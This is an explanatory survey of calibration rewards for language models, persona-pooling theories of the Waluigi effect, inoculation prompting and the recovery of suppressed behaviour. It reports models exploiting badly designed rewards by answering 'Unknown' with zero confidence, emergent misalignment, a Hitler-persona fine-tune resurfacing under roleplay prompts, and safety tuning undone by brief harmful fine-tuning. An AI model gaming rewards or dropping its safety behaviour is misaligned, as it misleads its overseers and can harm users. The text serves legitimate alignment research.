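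Instruction tuning makes models overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares open models with and without it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and finds that the tuned versions were overconfident whichever tuning dataset their developers had used. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the Llama 2 base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the preference-tuned chat version's answers depended more on the wording. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction and preference tuning hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

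Reinforcement learning with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the plain-probability rule again. If a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest, a calibrated model answers A 70% of the time and earns 0.58 on average. Always answering A earns 0.70, so that is the best policy.

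A KL penalty toward the base model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the base model is calibrated on these questions, the optimum gives A a probability of 78% with a penalty weight of β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.1. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so training doesn't push it toward accuracy.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

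c − (q − c)².

The table gives the rewards for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if the model states the true probability. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

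### Why the penalty has to be bounded

The correctness reward is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would receive an average penalty of 0.21.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for accuracy and calibration not to conflict. Write f(q) for the total reward when the answer is right and g(q) for the total when it is wrong. An honest model expects

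W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

If p rises slightly, W changes because the answer is right more often and because the model states a higher confidence. The change in stated confidence has no first-order effect, because under a proper rule the honest confidence already maximises expected reward. The slope of W is therefore f(p) − g(p). A better answer never lowers the expected reward as long as, at every stated confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

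For RLCR, the difference f(p) − g(p) is 2p, which is never negative. The difference is also never negative for the spherical score with a correctness reward of 1. With a log penalty and the same correctness reward, it is 1 + log(p/(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite correctness reward can keep it from becoming negative. Under this log reward, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.07, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. An answer with accurately stated confidence has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

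A bounded penalty can still be too large. If the Brier penalty is given double weight, the model earns more reward by giving up than by trying on every question where its chance of being right is below 50%. Even a log penalty, which is unbounded, is safe if its weight is small and the model cannot state confidences very close to zero.

### What the Brier reward did to stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty to keep it close to its original behaviour. They used HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table reports *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The last two columns show averages over six tests on other material.

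| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

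After training on correctness alone, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it reported complete certainty in every answer. RLCR reduced the error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

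RLCR taught the model something new here rather than restoring a base-model property, because the base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the other tests. Training on correctness alone lowered the error on HotpotQA but raised it to 0.46 on the other tests, while RLCR lowered both. The answer probabilities in the table come from the model trained on correctness alone, so they don't show whether RLCR also fixed the calibration of answer probabilities. Damani and colleagues explain the poor calibration of these probabilities by noting that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so the tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes the answer out.

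In maths, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy, 72.7% against 72.9%. A variant that began with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis reached 0.08. But its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, perhaps because the supervised fine-tuning caused forgetting.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger drop in accuracy when they trained with the same reward. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.8% on six maths tests with RLCR, compared with 56.9% with a correctness reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 52.1%, compared with 59.5%. RLCR improved calibration in both models. The proof that accuracy and calibration don't conflict applies to the optimum, which these models evidently didn't reach.

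Lee and Lee also ask the model for a confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, they penalise the gap between this and its confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, they penalise confidence in the reasoning. This brought accuracy back to 56.5% and 56.7% and improved calibration further. The extra terms make the reward improper, since the answer confidence that maximises expected reward is now below the true chance of success whenever the outcome is uncertain. That may have helped, because the errors that remained after RLCR were mostly overconfidence.

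### Rewards that beat the Brier score

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, let the reward for a correct answer depend on the stated confidence. They prove that a smooth reward encourages both honesty and effort exactly when it has the form

f(q) = f₀ + ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt and g(q) = g₀ − ∫ t w(t) dt,

with both integrals running from 0 to q, w never negative and f₀ at least as large as g₀. The function w is the same weight function that describes proper losses for two outcomes. If it rises with t, overstating confidence costs more than understating it by the same amount. The Brier score's constant weight treats the two errors alike.

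Tan and colleagues compared reward functions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on two sets of maths problems and two versions of HotpotQA. The first three columns cover the hardest questions in each set.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
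| Correctness + log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 31.4 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Weight proportional to 1/(5 − 4t) | 32.8 | 39.1 | 20.1 | 65.3 |
| Weight 1/(1 − t) | 31.7 | 29.2 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

Used alone, the Brier and log penalties each reduced accuracy to zero. Some of these models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Adding a correctness reward to the full log penalty or to the doubled Brier penalty did not always prevent this. Under both combined rewards, the model gave up on DeepMath entirely but kept attempting the hardest BigMath questions, even though it usually got them wrong and, according to the theory, would have scored better by giving up. A reward that fails the safety condition therefore carries a risk of being exploited, but how far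 a model exploits it depends on the data.

RLCR's Brier reward avoided this collapse but didn't have the best accuracy in any of the four columns. The log penalty with a small weight beat it by nearly three points on DeepMath, and a rising weight beat it by 1.6 points on BigMath. Differences this small may be due to chance. The drop to 29.2% on DeepMath with the weight 1/(1 − t) is much larger. The theory doesn't explain it, because that reward meets every condition for safety.

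The weights had roughly the predicted effect on stated confidence. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and the overconfidence shrank as the weight shifted towards high confidences. On BigMath, the Brier reward and the weight 1/(1 − t) both produced well-calibrated models. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false certainty could therefore choose a weight that rises with confidence, at some risk to accuracy.

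### Several answers at once

A single answer with a confidence of 0.4 gives no information about which other answers might be right. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Each answer's Brier penalty therefore has a third of the weight of a right answer, which is well within the safe range.

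The next table compares this with single-answer RLCR, which gets its three answers from three separate samples. Coverage is the paper's score for correct answers in a set of three.

| Task and training | Coverage | Accuracy of one answer (%) | Its calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, single | 0.65 | 55 | 0.02 |
| Medical diagnosis, three answers | 0.77 | 43 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing evidence, single | 0.22 | 17 | 0.13 |
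| HotpotQA with missing evidence, three answers | 0.27 | 19 | 0.31 |
| Programming, single | 0.89 | 27 | 0.53 |
| Programming, three answers | 1.38 | 48 | 0.37 |

Coverage rose on all three tasks. In a related test that rewarded only correctness, 30 diagnoses from a model trained to give sets included about eight different ones, compared with four from a single-answer model. This recovers some of the alternatives that diversity collapse hides, but it lists them in the text of one reply, and the model's answer probabilities could still be as concentrated as before. In diagnosis, the first answer in the set was also right 12 points less often than a single answer.

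On HotpotQA, calibration got worse because the model tended to make the confidences for its three answers add up to one. Fewer than 30% of its sets of answers included the right one, so the confidences should usually have added up to much less. Lower totals would have received a higher reward, but Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough to learn to produce them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces, so an existing habit can persist even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

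### Scoring the model's own probabilities

A similar reward can train the answer probabilities directly. Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of options and gives option a the probability pₐ. Training draws an option from this distribution and gives it the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. An option with a probability of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.3 if it is right and −0.7 if it is wrong. If such options are right 70% of the time, their average reward is zero.

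Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, derive what this does on average, crediting the observation to the developer Anthony Maio. The basic policy-gradient method multiplies the reward by the gradient of the sampled option's log-probability. The average over samples is

Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses pₐ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ. The result is half the gradient that improves the Brier score. Without the subtracted pₐ, only the gradient of the right option's probability would remain, as with the plain-probability loss. Subtracting pₐ adds the gradient of −½N², the same correction that made plain probability proper in the token loss.

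If the right option is known, sampling only adds noise, and Antunes and colleagues recommend using the Brier loss directly. Reinforcement learning is useful when the developer sees only the outcome of the choice the model made. If a model sends a court document to the wrong office, for example, the developer can't tell from the mistake which office was right.

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested this reward on a model that outputs a probability for each option and writes no text. After 200 steps of supervised training, they continued with either the reward or a supervised loss that adds cross-entropy to the Brier score. Accuracy on about 10,000 test decisions was 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% with the supervised loss, and calibration error was 0.076 and 0.093, respectively. The reward-trained model was worse at detecting missing evidence. It gave a firm answer to 21.6% of unanswerable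 questions, compared with 17.5% for the model trained with the supervised loss.

These are answer probabilities, the kind of confidence that base models tend to have and tuning tends to damage. But a much simpler method also reduced the damage: fitting a single temperature on separate labelled data cut the supervised model's calibration error from 0.093 to 0.026 without changing its most probable answer.

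Free-text answers have no fixed list of options, so *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) has the model answer the same question several times and measures confidence by how much the answers agree in meaning. The model never states a number. In addition to the correctness reward, a right answer is rewarded for agreeing with the other samples and a wrong answer for disagreeing. The paper reports that this confidence became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

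## Do theories of competing personas depend on the log score?

Base models learn from text by millions of authors and can continue a text in the voice of a polite assistant or a forum troll. Some researchers therefore describe a language model as a combination of *personas*, each with its own distribution over what comes next. On this view, fine-tuning changes how much weight each persona has. The most developed theory of this kind uses the log score in its definitions, so its conclusions might not hold under another scoring rule.

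### The Waluigi effect

The theory is meant to explain the Waluigi effect, an idea from an online forum. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, claims that after training a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to make the model show the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. In Nardo's example, a chatbot whose prompt establishes that it hates croissants is partly a character who hates them and partly one who secretly loves them.

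Nardo gives three reasons. Rules usually appear in texts where someone breaks them. Describing a character in detail takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite then takes very little more. And stories usually set a hero against a villain with the opposite traits. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argues that the effect shouldn't occur for simple properties that are already in the training data along with their opposites.

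Nardo also conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the Waluigi in control, because a rude reply rules out the polite character but a polite reply doesn't rule out a rude character who is pretending. This asymmetry isn't enough to establish the conjecture. Suppose the two characters start out equally likely, the polite one never insults anyone, and the pretender insults the user in half of its replies. Each polite reply doubles the odds that the character is truly polite, so the chance of ever seeing an insult is only 50%, however long the conversation lasts. The conjecture holds if the model's context holds only the last ten replies. The pretender's probability then never falls below 1 in 1,025, so an insult eventually appears.

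### Personas as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turn the idea into mathematics. Each persona i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over possible outcomes, such as the next token, and has a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to one. The model's distribution P is the *logarithmic pool* of the personas,

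P(o) proportional to P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × …

A persona's *welfare* from an outcome is the log score, log Pᵢ(o). It gains from joining the pool if its average welfare is higher for outcomes drawn from the pool than for outcomes drawn from its own distribution:

gainᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

This definition reflects the idea that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts. Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because language models are trained with cross-entropy.

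Proper scores are normally used to compare forecasts against a fixed distribution of outcomes. Here the forecast is fixed and the distribution of outcomes varies, so a persona's welfare is highest when the pool always produces the outcome that the persona considers most likely. Part of the theory's welfare gain comes only from the pool being more concentrated than the persona.

### Each scoring rule has its own way of pooling

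The usual alternative to logarithmic pooling is *averaging*, P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show how the choice between them corresponds to a choice of scoring rule. If G is the convex function behind a rule, the matching pool is the distribution whose gradient is the weighted average of the forecasters' gradients:

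∇G(P) = Σ wᵢ ∇G(Pᵢ),

up to a constant added to every entry. For the Brier score, this means averaging the probabilities themselves. For the log score, it means averaging their logarithms, which gives the logarithmic pool. The spherical score has a matching pool too. The tie to the base model worked in the same way, by adding the reward to a gradient.

Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of three equally trusted weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Averaging gives 35% and logarithmic pooling gives about 31%. To justify matching each scoring rule to a pooling method, they imagine a contractor who is paid for a forecast by a scoring rule and hires experts, paying each by the same rule multiplied by that expert's weight. If the contractor reports the pooled forecast that matches the rule, the profit is the same whatever happens, and no other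 report guarantees as much profit.

The two pools differ most when one persona assigns an outcome a probability near zero. Suppose a friendly persona and a hostile one have equal weight and choose between three replies.

| Reply | Friendly | Hostile | Logarithmic pool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.7000 | 0.10 | 0.428 | 0.400 |
| Change the subject | 0.2999 | 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.350 |
| Insult | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.250 |

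Under logarithmic pooling, the friendly persona almost rules out the insult by itself. If it gave the insult one chance in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the pooled probability would drop to 0.1%, while the average would stay at 25%. The effect is weaker when the persona has less weight. With a weight of 0.1 and one chance in ten thousand, the probability of an insult is 29% under logarithmic pooling and 45% under averaging.

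The pooling rule therefore affects what it takes to remove a behaviour. Under averaging, the probability of the insult stays at 25% or more as long as the hostile persona keeps half the weight and behaves as before. Under logarithmic pooling, it is enough for another persona to give the insult a very low probability. The insult then becomes very rare, even though the hostile persona is still there.

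Nardo's conjecture about long conversations relies on averaging the characters' probabilities, because Nardo assumes that anything likely for the Waluigi is fairly likely for the chatbot. Under logarithmic pooling with fixed weights, the chatbot would never produce a first insult if the polite character gave it zero probability. But Nardo describes the model as interpolating between the characters' logits, which is logarithmic pooling, so the post isn't consistent about which rule applies.

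Training with the log score does not settle it either. Lee and colleagues prove that the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(P ‖ Pᵢ), while the average minimises the weighted sum of KL(Pᵢ ‖ P). The second sum is the excess cross-entropy of a model that learns from text written by the personas. If several personas write in the same context, the model minimises cross-entropy by predicting the average of their distributions, weighted by how much each writes.

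The better argument for logarithmic pooling comes from the softmax. A language model's last layer adds contributions to each logit, and adding logits means multiplying probabilities. This is still true if developers replace cross-entropy with the Brier loss.

### When can every persona gain?

The first main result of Lee and colleagues is that all personas can gain together only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, let xᵢ be the probability that persona i gives to the first, and x the pool's probability. The gain is then

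gainᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

The pool always lies between the two personas. If they give a helpful reply probabilities of 60% and 90%, the pool gives it 79%. The first persona gains 0.075, because the pool gives a higher probability to the reply this persona already favours, and the second loses 0.25. If the personas favour different replies, the pool gives each persona's favoured reply a lower probability than that persona does, so both lose.

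With three outcomes, two personas can share a favourite while disagreeing about the rest. Lee and colleagues give a general construction. One case of it, with equal weights, has the personas

P₁ = (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and P₂ = (0.899, 0.001, 0.100).

Each persona gives the other's second choice very little probability. The logarithmic pool is (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), so it produces the shared favourite more often than either persona alone, and both gain. However, Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, such as personas that are each nearly certain of a different outcome, no choice of weights lets every persona gain.

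They prove that averaging never lets all personas gain when welfare is the log score. They do not examine other scores as welfare, so the results below for those scores are new derivations. The next table shows what each persona in the example gains under two kinds of welfare.

| Pool | Distribution | Gain, log score | Gain, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | (0.978, 0.011, 0.011) | +0.129 | +0.125 |
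| Average | (0.899, 0.0505, 0.0505) | −0.228 | −0.010 |

Changing the welfare doesn't change who gains, but changing the pool does. The failure of averaging is general. For any proper score, the gain is G(P) − G(Pᵢ) − D(P ‖ Pᵢ), so the weighted sum of the gains is

G(P) − Σ wᵢG(Pᵢ) − Σ wᵢD(P ‖ Pᵢ).

A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so the first two terms together are never positive. The divergences are never negative, so the sum is at most zero and the personas can't all gain. For the Brier score, the weighted sum simplifies to twice the difference between the squared length of the average and the average of the squared lengths.

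The personas therefore can't all gain under the Brier score with its matching pool, and the same is true of the spherical score with its matching pool. The spherical pool averages the vectors Pᵢ/‖Pᵢ‖, then adds a constant t ≥ 0 to every entry to bring the length back to one. The weighted sum of gains is ‖P‖ − t − Σ wᵢ‖Pᵢ‖. The entries of Pᵢ/‖Pᵢ‖ add up to 1/‖Pᵢ‖, so 1/‖P‖ is at least the weighted average of the values 1/‖Pᵢ‖. Therefore ‖P‖ is at most the weighted average of the ‖Pᵢ‖, and the weighted sum of gains can't be positive. In the example, each persona loses about 0.009.

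Other scoring rules besides the log score also allow everyone to gain. The power scores that run from the log score (a near 0) to the Brier score (a = 1) have matching pools that average Pᵢ^a, again up to a constant. At a = 0.5, the pool in the example is (0.928, 0.036, 0.036) and each persona gains 0.013. In this range, only the Brier score itself prevents everyone from gaining. For every a between 0 and 1, an example of this kind works if the second choices are rare enough, because the pool then gives the shared favourite most of the probability they lose.

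The two-outcome result holds under all these changes. It requires only that the pooled probability lie between the personas' probabilities and that the proper score treat the two outcomes alike. For a model trained with the Brier loss that still uses a softmax, the closest match in the table is logarithmic pooling with Brier welfare, where both personas gain.

### Does strengthening one persona strengthen its opposite?

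The second main result is meant to explain the Waluigi effect. Lee and colleagues represent each persona by its log-probabilities minus their average under P, and call this its *profile*, vᵢ. If the weights change by small amounts Δwᵢ, the model's log-probabilities change by about

Δw₁v₁ + Δw₂v₂ + …

Two profiles are aligned if their inner product, the average of v₁(o)v₂(o) under P, is zero or positive, and opposed if it is negative.

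Now suppose training raises Luigi's weight but must keep the whole distribution close to the old one, for example because of a KL penalty. The extra weight shifts the model in the direction of Luigi's profile. If that shift alone would exceed the permitted change, either an opposed persona must gain weight or another persona aligned with Luigi must lose some, to cancel part of it.

To obtain a Waluigi, Lee and colleagues consider a special case with only one opposed persona, where no aligned persona loses weight, and conclude that the opposed persona must gain weight. But these conditions contradict each other. The weights must sum to one, so if Luigi gains weight and no other aligned persona loses any, the opposed persona must lose weight. The model then moves even further towards Luigi and can't stay close to where it was.

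The general inequality still holds, and the special case does too after a small change. An unrelated persona, whose profile has an inner product of zero with Luigi's, can lose weight to both sides. Suppose there are four possible replies and the last two are harmful.

| Persona | Distribution | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Waluigi | (0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
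| Neutral | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Luigi and Waluigi both gain 0.1, and the pool stays exactly the same. Each harmful reply has a probability of 18% before and after the change under logarithmic pooling, and 19% under averaging.

The compensation argument therefore doesn't depend on the log score. It requires only an inner product and a limit on how far the model may move. For averaging, the profile becomes Pᵢ − P, the inner product is the ordinary dot product, and the limit is on squared distance. This version is simpler than the original because the change in an average is exactly Σ Δwᵢ(Pᵢ − P), while logarithmic pooling requires an approximation.

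But the example also shows a weakness in the theory's account of the Waluigi effect. Waluigi's weight doubled, yet the model's behaviour did not change. Nardo claims that the opposite behaviour becomes easier to bring out with a prompt. To derive that, the theory would need to describe how prompts change the weights, which a bound on the weights doesn't do.

The weights are also not unique. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct personas, with almost any weights chosen in advance. So a rise in Waluigi's weight may reflect only how someone chose to divide the model into personas. Lee and colleagues also want to keep the model close to its old distribution, to preserve the property that every persona gains. They prove that this property survives small changes to the model, but their proof keeps all the weights fixed and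 adjusts the personas instead, so preserving it doesn't require changes in some weights to offset changes in others.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and say that the personas need not be interpretable or correspond to identifiable parts of a real model. They also note that the results are first-order approximations, reliable only for small changes.

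### Bringing out a bad persona in order to suppress it

In their third result, Lee and colleagues suggest a training strategy for making a set of bad outcomes rarer, which is to first bring out the Waluigi and then suppress it. They prove that, to first order and for the same KL budget, this can reduce the bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

The argument is geometric. Weight changes can move the model only in directions that combine the personas' profiles. The best small step follows whichever of these directions leads most directly away from the bad outcomes. The reduction in bad outcomes is proportional to the length of the projection of the bad-outcome direction onto the available ones. Bringing out a new persona adds a direction, which can never shorten the projection, and lengthens it if the new direction contains information about the bad outcomes that the old ones lacked.

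Suppose four replies are equally likely and only the fourth is harmful. With Luigi's profile alone, training can lower the probabilities of the third and fourth replies only together. With a KL budget of 0.005, the best step reduces the harmful reply's probability from 25% to about 22.5%. Adding a Waluigi that favours the fourth reply over the third lets training lower the fourth without also lowering the third, and the same budget then reduces the harmful reply's probability to about 20.7%.

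This result also holds when the scoring rule changes. With averaging and a limit on squared distance, the best reduction is again a projection, and it is exact as long as no probability reaches zero. In the example, the added direction improves the reduction by the same factor of √3.

However, the proof does not require the new persona to be bad. A benign persona that favours the third reply over the fourth adds the same direction with its sign reversed, and gives the same improvement. The theorem supports giving training finer control over the model, and adding a Waluigi is only one way to do that. The theorem also compares only the suppression steps, so it leaves out the step of bringing out the Waluigi and the damage the Waluigi may do if suppression fails. If training can already move every logit freely, a new persona adds no new direction.

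### What experiments come closest?

The closest experiments use *inoculation prompting*, in which developers ask for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then drop the request afterwards. Developers have mostly used it against emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) finds that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost completely prevents this for three narrow datasets, while the models still learn the narrow task.

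The method brings out a bad persona but does not then train against it, so it tests only half of the strategy that Lee and colleagues propose. Its effect may also have a simpler explanation. If the prompt already makes the bad answers likely, cross-entropy has only a small gradient on them, so training changes the model less.

Another 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, reports results that fit this explanation. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote training answers that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as playfulness with brevity. Models trained with a request for brevity became almost as playful as those trained without it, but showed almost none of the brevity. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to be better at keeping the model from learning it. In one case, a prompt brought out more of the trait than the training answers contained. According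 to the paper's model, training should then reduce the trait, which is closer to bringing out a persona and then suppressing it.

The suppression may hold only under some prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that teach it to answer as Hitler, and inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, against 11% for models trained without the instruction. But under some system prompts about roleplaying, the inoculated models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, against 31% without inoculation. The paper reports that two inoculation prompts gave very different results, so these figures show only what can happen.

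None of these experiments compares scoring rules or measures whether personas combine by multiplication or averaging. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning does more than change the weights of existing personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that none of eight toxic personas reproduces how models trained on insecure code answer a questionnaire about moral values.

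## Can suppressed behaviour come back, and does the loss affect how easily?

A behaviour that a model no longer shows may still be recoverable. Researchers test for this in four main ways, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

### What each measurement can miss

The simplest way to check for suppressed behaviour is to sample replies to ordinary prompts and count how many show it. This shows what most users will see, but it can miss rare behaviour. If a thousand replies contain no insults, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

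Drawing more samples can reveal rarer behaviour, but some behaviour is too rare to find this way. For a single token, researchers can instead read the probability directly from the softmax. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) did this for unwanted tokens on the worst of its test prompts. Training cut their probability by between 47 and 83 orders of magnitude, depending on the size of the model, leaving it positive but too small to detect by sampling. The paper cautions that these token probabilities don't measure how often a model gives harmful answers, because it can word such answers in many ways.

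Another approach is to measure how much retraining it takes to bring the behaviour back. The result is hard to interpret without a control model that never had the behaviour, because some things are quick to learn from scratch. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) includes such a control. Its small chess models first learned to respond when their king was in check, then lost the skill through gradient ascent, which trains a model to raise the loss instead of lowering it. Ordinary training then resumed without any examples of a king in check. Within 12 steps, the models' king-safety scores recovered to between 0.81 and 0.91, while the scores of models that had never learned the skill changed by less than 0.03.

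The result also depends on the retraining data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had gone through 50 steps of gradient ascent recovered nothing when retrained on harmless texts about the forgotten topic. It recovered the forgotten keywords after a few updates on harmless texts with a sentence structure similar to that of the forgotten texts.

Finally, researchers can look for traces inside the network, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read some piece of information from the model's internal activations. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe could still read a secret perfectly after edits had suppressed it, and one to three gradient steps on the secret restored it. (The unedited model needed two steps by the same measure, so the count is too coarse to rank the edits.)

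A probe may also find information that the model no longer uses. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested for this in speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. These models relearned the first language faster than control models did. Removing the earliest layers eliminated this advantage, so the traces of the first language in those layers had helped the models relearn it.

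*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives a good example of the measurements disagreeing. It trained three models to take one side in everyday questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side almost every time. With more training, they became worse at taking the other side when told to, and the final Llama-3.1 models could hardly do it at all.

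Sampling and prompting no longer drew the other view out of these Llama models. A few updates of training on a different task, identifying which answer expresses which view, then raised their ability to take either side on request from near zero to over 90%. They mostly kept their trained default. The two tasks use similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between them.

### Why a KL tie always leaves something behind

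The optimum under a KL penalty never reduces an answer's probability to zero, because the factor exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward. Huang describes this in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model* as shrinking the probability of unaligned outputs without truncating it to zero.

Huang also claims that probability always moves from the worse group of answers to the better one if the better group's probabilities correlate positively with reward and the worse group's negatively. That doesn't follow, because probabilities that correlate with r may not correlate the same way with exp(r/β). A group with a lower average reward can still gain probability if it contains more of the highest-scoring answers.

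The formula also explains why a change of prompt can bring a behaviour back. If insults earn less reward than polite replies by an amount Δ, then

odds of an insult after tuning = odds before × exp(−Δ/β).

Suppose the last factor is 1/1,000. If the base model insults the user in one reply out of twenty, the tuned model does so in about one out of 19,000. But if the prompt looks like a hostile forum thread, and the base model would continue it with an insult 95% of the time, the tuned model still does so 1.9% of the time. If the base model's rate is 99.9%, the tuned model's is 50%. These figures assume the same reward gap for every prompt, but they show that a KL tie preserves the base model's sensitivity to context along with its habits.

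Dierking and colleagues propose a second KL penalty to stop lower-scoring views from dwindling as the tie to the base model weakens. This penalty compares the mix of views in the model's answers with a mix the developer has chosen. In their analysis, every view with a positive share in the chosen mix keeps a positive share in the answers even as the tie vanishes, though that share can be very small if the view's reward is low.

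### Refusals that go only a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-tuned chat models with their base models on harmful answers, token by token. The KL divergence between them was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so tuning had mostly changed how the answer begins.

Base models can already complete a refusal once it has been started. Llama-2-7B, without any safety tuning, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has learned to open with a refusal can therefore look safe even if little else about it has changed.

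This kind of safety was easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of the same model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The largest changes were again at the first few tokens.

Those models are old, but the explanations researchers have since offered are not specific to them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to training on text in sequence, which all the usual methods do. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive gradients from the whole answer.

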